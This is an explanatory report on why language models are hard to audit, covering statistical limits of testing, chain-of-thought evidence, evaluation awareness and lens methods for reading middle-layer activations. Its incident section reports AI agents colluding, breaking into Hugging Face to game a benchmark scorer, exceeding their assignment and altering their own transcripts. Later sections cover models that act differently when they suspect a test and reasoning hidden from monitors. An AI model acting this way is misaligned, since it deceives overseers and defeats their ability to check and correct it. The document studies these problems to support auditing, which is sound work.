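# The black-box problem in large language models, and whether reading their middle layers can make them auditable

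## What can be seen of a language model, and what an audit has to show

The black-box problem in large language models is that people can record more of a model's computation than they can explain. A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Such models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as agents that write software or carry out other tasks on a computer. Anyone can read a model's input and output. To get from one to the other, the model performs a long series of calculations on lists of numbers, and nobody, including the model's own engineers, can fully explain what those calculations accomplish.

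The black-box problem matters beyond specialists because developers have to decide whether a model is fit for release, and regulators have to decide whether it meets the law. Researchers can now translate some of the numbers in the middle of a model into words, but they disagree about how much an audit can rely on these partial translations. Some think a model's behaviour and written reasoning are enough evidence. Others think the translations already let an audit establish more than behaviour and written reasoning can. A third group wants a much fuller understanding of models, or models built to be readable from the start.

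### From prompt to answer

In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, though it is hard to see how anyone could reach the answer without identifying the animal.

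Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Anthropic keeps the model's weights (also called parameters) private. These are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. OpenAI released another transformer, gpt-oss-120b, for anyone to download, so its actual sizes are easier to find. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that it has 116.8 billion weights.

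A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 201,088. We treat each of the eleven words in the spider prompt as one token. The model then looks up each token's row of 2,880 numbers in a table called the embedding. The row for "webs" is the same in every sentence, so at this point nothing connects the webs to the legs.

From here on the model keeps a running list of 2,880 numbers at each of the eleven positions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running list the residual stream. The stream does no computing of its own. The layers do that, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b, and each one reads from the stream and adds something back, in two steps. Attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones: at "is", it can bring in what the stream holds at "legs" and "webs".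 A second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then works on each position separately. If a₁ and m₁ stand for what attention and the MLP add in layer 1, and x₀ for the original row from the table, the stream at the end is a plain sum:

x₃₆ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₃₆ + m₃₆)

Whatever a layer adds therefore stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. The sum is more complicated than it looks because each term depends on all the terms before it.

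In the last step, the model multiplies the final list at the last position, "is", by a fixed matrix called the unembedding, which gives a score for each of the 201,088 tokens. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program then picks a likely token, here "8", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one.

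A user sees the prompt and the "8", and some services also show the probabilities. The user doesn't see the activations, which are the lists of numbers the model holds at each layer and each position in the text while it runs. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, the spider prompt produces 11 × 36 = 396 activations, or 1,140,480 numbers, not counting the values inside the attention and MLP blocks. These numbers are easy to print, but none of them is labeled "spider".

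Researchers can sometimes recover the label. In the Claude paper, they used a tool that turns activations into words and found "spider" in Sonnet's intermediate layers. When they replaced it with "ant", the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". This report calls the output of any such tool, whether words or scores, a reading. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and became predictions of the next word in the last few layers, which is why so much of this research concentrates on the middle layers.

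One running list per position is a simplification for some newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an open-weight model of 1.6 trillion weights whose residual stream holds several lists side by side at each position and mixes them from layer to layer. The layers still read from a shared stream and write back to it.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks more like an explanation than any other part of the process, and gpt-oss-120b puts it in a separate channel from the answer for the user. But it is also output, and every word of it comes from the same unembedding step that produced the "8". Each written word becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can affect the computation, but it may not describe that computation accurately. Researchers call an explanation or a reading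 faithful when it matches what the model is computing and does not merely sound plausible.

### Two meanings of "black box"

At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany said that AIs are black boxes. James Henry, an amateur researcher, argued in a short talk the same day that they are not. Henry later realized that they barely disagreed, because Shoshany meant that nobody fully understands these systems, while Henry meant that anyone who holds the weights can look inside (*The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, 2026).

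A language model can be opaque because outsiders lack access to it. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's parameter count or the details of its architecture. Outsiders therefore cannot even count the model's activations, let alone inspect their values. A developer can quickly end this kind of opacity by publishing the weights, but people would still not understand how the model works.

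Philosophers had described the more persistent kind of opacity before language models, in large scientific simulations. In 2009, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements. In 2016, Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions at once and the way people reason, at human scale and by looking for meanings. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford questioned the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

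*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) draws the most useful distinctions for language models. Creel sets aside secrecy and users' lack of training, and asks what even skilled people with full access may not know. They may not know which algorithm the system follows (functional transparency), how the code carries it out (structural transparency), or what happened in one particular run, on particular hardware and data (run transparency). A person can have any one of these without the others. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b can have nearly complete run transparency for the spider prompt, since they can see the input, the weights and every intermediate value, but they still won't know which algorithm the model follows. Creel points out that someone with a neural network's input and weights can trace each neuron's response and predict the output, and still not know why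 the network got the answer right or how much each neuron contributed.

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed in 2016 that a model counts as "simulatable" if a person can step through all its calculations for a prediction in reasonable time. No one could do this by hand for gpt-oss-120b, which uses about 5.1 billion of its weights for each token. At one multiplication a second, a single token would take about 160 years. Even someone who finished would have followed only one path from one input to one output, which Creel does not accept as transparency of the whole system.

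Much of today's argument about auditing AI repeats a disagreement between Humphreys and Creel about whether opacity matters. Humphreys thought that where opacity cannot be removed, computational scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that there is often no independent way to check a result, so inspecting the process is the only way to catch a mistake.

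The climate models that part of this literature had in mind became opaque as programmers added patches until nobody could follow the whole. A person still wrote each patch, whereas nobody wrote the part of a language model that leads from webs to spiders to eight. *Beyond Pattern Matching*, a 2026 preprint by Kelly, describes these systems as "trained rather than designed" and uses David Marr's three levels of explanation to locate the gap in what people understand about them. People know the task that training sets, which is to predict the next token, and the operations that the hardware performs, which are mostly matrix multiplications, but they know much less about the procedure in between.

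Developers also trained earlier neural networks, but an image classifier has one job and can be checked against a list of right answers. A language model's training task reveals very little about whether the model will flatter its users, leak their data or write insecure code, and no complete specification exists to check its behavior against. Elhage and colleagues observed that even years after training, developers and users of large models routinely discover capabilities they had not known about, some of them harmful. An auditor therefore cannot start from a list of what the system does and has to draw one up as part of the audit.

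### Audits and the claims they support

An audit of a language model aims to support a stated claim about the model, either to someone who did not build it or to the developer before release. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing in general as evaluating a system systematically, often against criteria fixed in advance. An audit can be retrospective, looking at what a system has done, or prospective, looking at what it would do in new situations.

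What auditors can examine depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define black-box access as being able only to send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs. White-box access lets auditors see the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how much a result would shift if a weight or activation changed slightly) and train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two, as when auditors can see the probabilities of the next token. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. People disagree about how much access auditors should have, and the answer depends partly on what the audit needs to show.

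An audit can most easily show that a problem is present, because one example is enough. A mechanic who finds a crack in a brake hose has shown that the car has a fault, however sound the other parts are. Similarly, one transcript in which a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon shows that the model has a fault, though the auditor needs some luck or skill to find it.

Showing that a problem is absent, or rarer than some rate, is much harder. Suppose an inspector opens 1,000 tins, drawn at random from a large shipment, and finds none spoiled. If 0.3% of the shipment were spoiled, a sample of that size would contain no spoiled tins only about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The inspector can therefore say with some confidence that fewer than 3 tins in 1,000 are spoiled, but not that none are. Cen and Alur propose treating audits in general as hypothesis tests of this sort.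 They compare the starting hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Auditors who presume a model safe until someone finds a fault may reach a different verdict from auditors who presume the opposite, even on the same evidence.

It is hard to test a language model on a representative sample of inputs. A vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows about 10⁵⁸ possible prompts of eleven tokens, most of them gibberish, and an auditor cannot draw at random from what users will type next year. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators have to rely on rules of thumb about which inputs are relevant, and that these have proved unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Very rare failures can also matter. A failure in one conversation per million would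 happen a hundred times a day in a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day.

An audit that finds no problem also means little unless its method would have detected one. To test a method, researchers deliberately train models to have a known flaw and check whether the method finds it. These models are called model organisms, a term borrowed from biology.

Sometimes a fault is already known and people want to find its cause. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, it might have misread an instruction or followed a command that somebody planted in a web page it had opened, and each cause calls for a different repair. Accurate predictions are not enough to identify the cause. Creel's example is a 1978 model of American elections, in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win again. The correlation is fairly robust, but it doesn't explain how a strong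 economy leads to that win. The exchange of "spider" for "ant" is better evidence because the researchers changed one thing inside the computation and the answer changed with it.

The last kind of claim is about how a model will behave under new conditions, and it is the one most people want from an audit. A driving examiner who passes a learner on a dry afternoon is in effect vouching for how that person will drive on icy roads at night. The examiner relies on extensive shared knowledge of how people drive and which skills carry over from one road to another. Auditors have little such knowledge about language models, so predicting a model's behavior in the world from its test results rests on assumptions they may have no way to check.

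A language model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, just as a learner may drive more carefully with an examiner in the car. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. An auditor can read it when it appears in the chain of thought, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports signs of it in the activations, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared during safety tests. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass many behavioural audits, and the results would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

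## The view that behaviour and written reasoning are evidence enough

A language model can harm people only through its outputs, such as dangerous advice to a patient or a command that deletes a customer's files, and these outputs can be recorded. People who think behaviour is enough for an audit therefore argue that if a model's outputs are harmless in every situation that matters, nobody needs to care what its middle layers were doing, and that no reassuring reading of those layers makes up for harmful outputs.

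### Testing from the outside

An auditor could ask a developer for the training data, the training procedure, the architecture without its weights, or the chance to query the finished model. Cen and Alur compare these four kinds of access and conclude that an audit almost always needs the ability to query the model. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on choices such as the learning algorithm. An auditor who has only the data may learn that it underrepresents some group, but not how a particular model will treat that group. Access to only the training procedure or the architecture has the same limitation.

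The procedures used to build a system are still worth examining. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional content, and the company didn't detect the problem until 2019. An earlier audit might have pushed Facebook to justify that weighting or drop it. But only the finished model gives direct evidence about the system people will use.

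Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. A crash lab can put this year's car and next year's through the same test, even if the engine has changed completely. An auditor can likewise send the same prompts to two models with different architectures and compare the answers. A tool built to read an ordinary residual stream might need reworking for DeepSeek-V4, which keeps several lists of numbers at each position, but the prompts would work unchanged. The auditor can also test invented situations that have not come up yet, and the developer does not have to reveal the model's weights.

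Their last argument compares software with people. If an auditor checked a company's hiring managers for discrimination by giving them made-up applications to judge, the managers would know about the audit and could easily hide their preferences. An AI system, by contrast, can be queried repeatedly, and Cen and Alur consider the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how it would behave in practice. That is a reasonable assumption for a program that scores job applications, but a much less safe one for a language model that can recognise a test, since it could behave differently during an audit, as the managers could.

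Outside testing may be enough for some audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools that focuses on outcomes, such as the rates at which a tool selects men and women. An auditor can estimate those rates from inputs and outputs if the test applications resemble the real ones. But Cen and Alur note that black-box tests cannot establish what a developer intended and may not show whether a model acted unreasonably in a specific case. They call black-box access the minimum, so the view that behaviour and written reasoning are always enough goes further than theirs.

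### What a clean test run proves

The inspector who opened 1,000 tins and found none spoiled was using a rule that works for any number of trials. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of some population of inputs, and an auditor draws *n* of them independently at random. The chance that the model passes every trial is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, set

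(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16% for 3,000 trials.

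The 95% confidence describes how reliable the testing method is over repeated use. If a developer tested twenty versions of a model, each with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% and so a 5% chance of showing no failures, it should expect one version to show none. If it published only that result, the 95% figure would be meaningless. Cen and Alur list repeated testing of this kind among the unsolved problems of their approach.

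They also point out that a statistical test can reject its starting hypothesis but can never confirm it. If the auditor starts by assuming that the model is safe, a run without failures doesn't confirm that assumption, and the developer does best by handing over as little evidence as possible. For the 3,000 trials to count in the model's favour, the auditor has to start by assuming that the failure rate is at least 0.1%, which trials without failures can reject. The developer then has a reason to allow more tests.

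The arithmetic is sound, but the conditions it depends on are easy to break. Three thousand rewordings of one prompt are not 3,000 independent trials. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Most seriously, the bound covers only inputs like the ones tested. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the test set, the model might fail on all of it, so the auditor could promise only that the overall failure rate is below about 1.1%. Ten times as many trials would lower this to about 1.01%.

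The rule also bounds only a rate, and people sometimes want a guarantee about the worst case, such as that no input from some large set will make a model's output exceed a given level of toxicity. Random trials can disprove such a guarantee but can't prove it. Auditors who care about the worst case do better to search for violations, choosing each prompt based on the answers so far. Cen and Alur expect such searches to catch more violations for the same rate of false alarms. But the prompts are then no longer a random sample, so the auditor can't apply 3/*n* if the search finds nothing.

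### Written reasoning as a second source

Even after a perfect test run, an auditor doesn't know why the model did what it did. The chain of thought can help explain this, and it can also reveal near misses, such as when a model considers cheating but decides against it.

Written reasoning is a fairly new source of evidence. According to *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI first became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up reasoning models. The models' structure also gives reason to expect the chain of thought to be informative. In gpt-oss-120b, information can pass through at most 36 layers before the model has to write a token. If a problem takes more sequential steps than that, some intermediate results have to go through the written text, where a person can read them, though the model may not write them in plain English.

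In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and written reasoning. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

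OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than stealing answers. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway.

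The finding about the agents' motive is the best argument for relying on written reasoning. An agent that wants the answer key and one that wants to study the scorer might break into the same server in the same way, so a record of the break-in would not show which motive an agent had. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary under the same title, says the team took the agents' reasons from their chains of thought. The agents' messages to each other support that account, since most of their joint work in the day or so before the attack was aimed at making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. The two sources are not fully independent, because the same agents wrote both, but it would be odd for hundreds of agents to keep up a false motive in both their private reasoning and their messages.

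Agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, to show something other than what they had run. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, and its automated search had missed at least one alteration that the team knew about. At least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%.

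The agents altered the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. One of them wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR is unsure why they left the reasoning alone, but suggests that OpenAI's models may have had little reason to worry about who reads their chains of thought, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. The reasoning may therefore have been better evidence here than the log of behaviour. If METR's suggestion is right, that advantage depends on a training policy that any developer could change.

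No person could have read 1,300 of these transcripts in six days, even though anyone can read a chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. These AI analysts made errors that the team took some time to catch, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no lies in their work but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

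The investigators could at least measure how complete their evidence was by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. Such checks matter because the first transcripts OpenAI provided, about 285, came from a search for signs of intrusion, and the team significantly revised its account after a broader search added many more.

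The investigators could not test the model behind about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. Unlike an ordinary black-box auditor, the investigators had the model's raw reasoning but could not send it a prompt. They could not put it back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it would attack again. Their evidence establishes that the problem was present and gives a credible account of its cause. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which would have been hard to find out without the model.

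Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the word "activation" does not appear in the reports that METR and OpenAI published on the incident. As far as those reports show, nobody looked inside the model during the attack or afterwards, which Henry regards as a missed opportunity. But Henry also quotes a statement from OpenAI that supports relying on written reasoning. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's estimate of its own product's performance, but it is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans.

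### When the model recognises the test

OpenAI later turned the incident into a behavioural test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra 0%. That is a large change, but its precision depends on the number of trials, since 100 clean trials would show only that Astra's true rate is probably below about 3%. The result is also evidence about real work only if Astra would act the same way when it did not suspect a test.

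Developers have started to measure how often their models suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, which uses more than what the model writes. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 6 or more in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models.

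Evaluators could throw out the affected trials. If awareness had shaped the model's choices in 43% of 3,000 clean trials, 1,710 would be left, and the bound would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.18%. That would be tolerable if the discarded trials were a random selection, but they probably wouldn't be. A scenario that strongly tempts a model, for example by leaving a password next to an impossible task, is also likely to look staged, so the remaining trials may be the ones in which the model had least reason to misbehave.

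The 43% figure also doesn't measure how the awareness affected the model's behaviour. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and behave worse. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 departs from this in either direction. One way to find out is to suppress the awareness inside the model and rerun the test, as Anthropic did with an earlier model, but this requires access to the activations.

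An auditor with only transcripts would not have found the 43% either. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which covers the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

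People who favour behavioural evidence can answer that this is a reason to build better tests. A test built from real work should be harder to recognise, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on traffic from Codex, the company's coding tool. Developers can also monitor models in actual use, as Anthropic does for work inside the company. Monitoring avoids the question of whether a test is realistic, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

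### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Written reasoning is weaker evidence if a model does less of its thinking in writing, or writes it in a form that people struggle to follow. Anthropic found the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models. In September 2026, press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described a technique called recurrent depth, which lets GPT-6 Astra work outside the usual step-by-step sequence. In published designs of this type, the model sends its residual stream through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. If gpt-oss-120b went through its layers four times, it could take 144 steps between tokens instead of 36, and so do more of its work on a hard problem in steps that nobody can read.

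Developers therefore have to measure whether written reasoning is still useful to a monitor, a property OpenAI calls monitorability. The company gives it 28 pages of the Astra system card, with an outside evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. It tests monitorability separately under ordinary and adversarial conditions. The adversarial tests include measures of how far the model can control its chain of thought and whether it can evade a monitor. If a monitor does well under ordinary conditions, an auditor can use it to find out why a model misread an instruction. To conclude that a model has no hidden plan because none appears in its reasoning, the auditor also needs evidence from adversarial tests that the model could not have kept such a plan out.

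Defenders of written reasoning can accept all this and still ask what would work better on a hard task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. Henry quotes that assessment and accepts that it describes the Hugging Face case. The eleven-token spider prompt produced 396 activations, so a million-token transcript would produce 36 million in a model of the same size. A researcher who wanted to read a few of them would probably first search the chain of thought for the place where something went wrong.

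## How a lens turns a middle-layer activation into words

Suppose the researcher has found the place in the chain of thought where an agent went wrong and picked one activation there. In gpt-oss-120b, that activation is a list of 2,880 numbers. People who think partial readings already help audits have to show that they can turn such a list into words, and that the words relate to what the model does next. The simplest tools for turning activations into words are lenses. A lens uses the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

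### Taking the last step early

A language model already has a way of turning 2,880 numbers into words, namely the unembedding and softmax at the end of its computation. In 2020 a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist applied this last step to lists from earlier layers. The method is known as the logit lens, after the usual name for a token's score. If h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ at some position in the text, and W_U is the unembedding, the reading is

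softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the normalisation the model applies just before the unembedding. It multiplies each number by a fixed amount and then divides the whole list by its overall size. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the division affects how confident a reading looks but not the order of the words, because every word's score is divided by the same number.

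The logit lens can work because the residual stream is a running sum. The stream after layer 30 is an unfinished version of the final one, and the last few layers may not add much. *U-Space* (2026) describes the logit lens's hidden assumption that all the remaining layers pass the stream on unchanged.

*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applies the logit lens to a variant of the spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model with 34 layers. The layers it shows start at layer 15, and in the lower ones the top words are possible continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

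The logit lens does worse in earlier layers because layers also change how the stream encodes things. The direction that represents "spider" a third of the way through a model may not be the one that the unembedding scores as "spider" at the end, so the lens can misread it.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) call the logit lens useful but often brittle. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, they trained a small translator for each layer, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers. Training adjusts the matrix and the list until the translated activation predicts the model's final output as well as possible. On models of up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens was more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens.

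The tuned lens is the best choice for someone who wants to know early what a model will say. An auditor can wait for the output and is more interested in the steps before it. On a question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated middle step was "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward. The translator had learned to predict the answer, which displaced the step that led to it. In the first third of the model, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant list, which is the same whatever the activation contains.

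### From prediction to cause and effect

Those last results come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They compared the older lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They built it by measuring how the end of the computation changes when a middle-layer activation changes slightly, without training anything to predict the answer.

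The J-lens for a layer ℓ is built from rates that measure how the activation there affects the final layer's activations. If one number in the activation at position t of a single prompt changes slightly, the effect passes through the remaining layers, and attention carries it to later positions. The final layer's activation therefore shifts slightly at position t and at every later position t′. Dividing each shift by the size of the original change gives a rate of change. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, each activation has 2,880 numbers, so each pair of positions gives a 2,880 × 2,880 table of about 8.3 million rates. This table is called a Jacobian matrix and is written ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t. In practice, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, calculates the same rates exactly without changing the activation.

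Next, average the tables over many prompts, over all positions t in each prompt, and over all positions t′ from t onward:

J_ℓ = E over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

E stands for the average, which Gurnee and colleagues took over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. They need to compute it only once per model, and this produces one matrix for each layer.

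To read an activation, multiply it by that matrix and then take the model's usual last step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The reading is the list of words with the highest scores. If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens again.

Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that prompt uses the word. In the spider prompt, pushing the activation toward "spider" should raise the score of "8", because the sentence asks about legs. In a story about a cellar, the same push might raise "cobweb" or "scream". These effects differ from text to text and largely cancel out in the average, leaving the effect that many texts share, an increased likelihood that the model says "spider". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that the averaged direction for a word is exactly the direction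 in which a small push raises that word's score fastest, on average across contexts.

The J-lens counts effects on later positions because a model often computes something well before it outputs it. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, when the next word was "Prepared". A measure of effects on the next word alone could easily miss such a plan. Counting later positions seems to matter less in practice than this example suggests, since the main findings held up when Gurnee and colleagues counted only effects at the current position.

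The J-lens is an approximation because it replaces all the later layers with one fixed matrix, the averaged Jacobian, although those layers respond differently to different inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes the gap between this matrix and the best possible linear readout to the later layers not being linear and to activations not following a bell-shaped distribution. A J-lens reading therefore describes what an activation tends to make the model say across many texts, and the same activation could do something else in the text at hand.

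On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens found the animal at an earlier layer than the logit lens did. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more broadly on six sets of prompts whose unstated middle step they already knew. The J-lens found that step more reliably than either older lens on all six sets, even with a matrix averaged over as few as ten passages. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, and they still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice.

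### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a model has two numbers in each activation, three words in its vocabulary and no normalisation. The unembedding has one row per word: (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "web" and (−1, −1) for "the". The activation to read is h = (0.2, 2).

A lens scores a word by multiplying the word's row by the activation, number by number, and adding the results. With the logit lens, "web" scores 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 2 = 2 and ranks first.

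Now suppose that, on average, the later layers swap the two numbers, so that J turns (0.2, 2) into (2, 0.2). The J-lens applies the same rows to the swapped list:

| Word | Row | Logit-lens score | Logit-lens probability | J-lens score | J-lens probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 14% | 2 | 85% |
| web | (0, 1) | 2 | 85% | 0.2 | 14% |
| the | (−1, −1) | −2.2 | 1% | −2.2 | 1% |

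The activation is the same in both cases. The logit lens gives "web" because it treats the second number as having the meaning that position will have only after the swap.

To see what averaging does in this example, suppose J is the average of Jacobians from two prompts. The first turns (0.2, 2) into (2, 3.2), because in that prompt the second number also promotes "web". The second turns it into (2, −2.8), because there the same number suppresses "web". The first prompt alone would put "web" on top, but the average is (2, 0.2), which puts "spider" there instead.

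The same arithmetic lets researchers edit an activation. Each word has a direction at this layer, given by its row of the product W_U J. The direction for "spider" is (0, 1) and for "web" it is (1, 0), so the activation contains 2 units of "spider" and 0.2 units of "web". Swapping the two amounts gives h = (2, 0.2), and the J-lens now gives "web" a probability of 85%.

In a real model, the directions for two words usually overlap. Researchers therefore solve for the amounts of both directions in the activation together, exchange them, and leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. They then run the model's later layers on the edited activation. This step tests the model because the exchange necessarily changes the lens's reading but might not change the model's answer.

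### The J-space

A model the size of gpt-oss-120b would have 201,088 J-lens directions in a space of only 2,880 dimensions, so combining enough of them could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be written as a weighted sum of at most k J-lens directions, with no negative weights. They usually set k no higher than 25.

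The two-number model shows why the limit matters. If k is 1, its J-space consists of three rays from the origin, one for each word. The point on them nearest to (0.2, 2) is (0, 2), which is 2 units of "spider" and leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0). If k is 2, combinations of the three directions reach every point in the plane, so the J-space excludes nothing. Gurnee and colleagues chose a k of about 25, though they call the exact value somewhat arbitrary. They based it on rebuilding real activations, adding one J-lens direction at a time until the next helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this typically happened after about 25 directions.

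The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. But neither the paper nor Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), concludes that Claude has experiences.

### Changing the word and watching the answer

Replacing the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". This would not have happened if the directions only reflected a computation going on elsewhere.

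Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 70% of trials on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded much less often.

The model seems to have used the animal before it had worked out the number. Swapping the middle step (here, the animal) took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If swapping the animals changed the answer only because the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

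In another experiment, Anthropic replaced "France" with "China" under different questions. It reports that Claude then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. A single edit could not have changed all four answers if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

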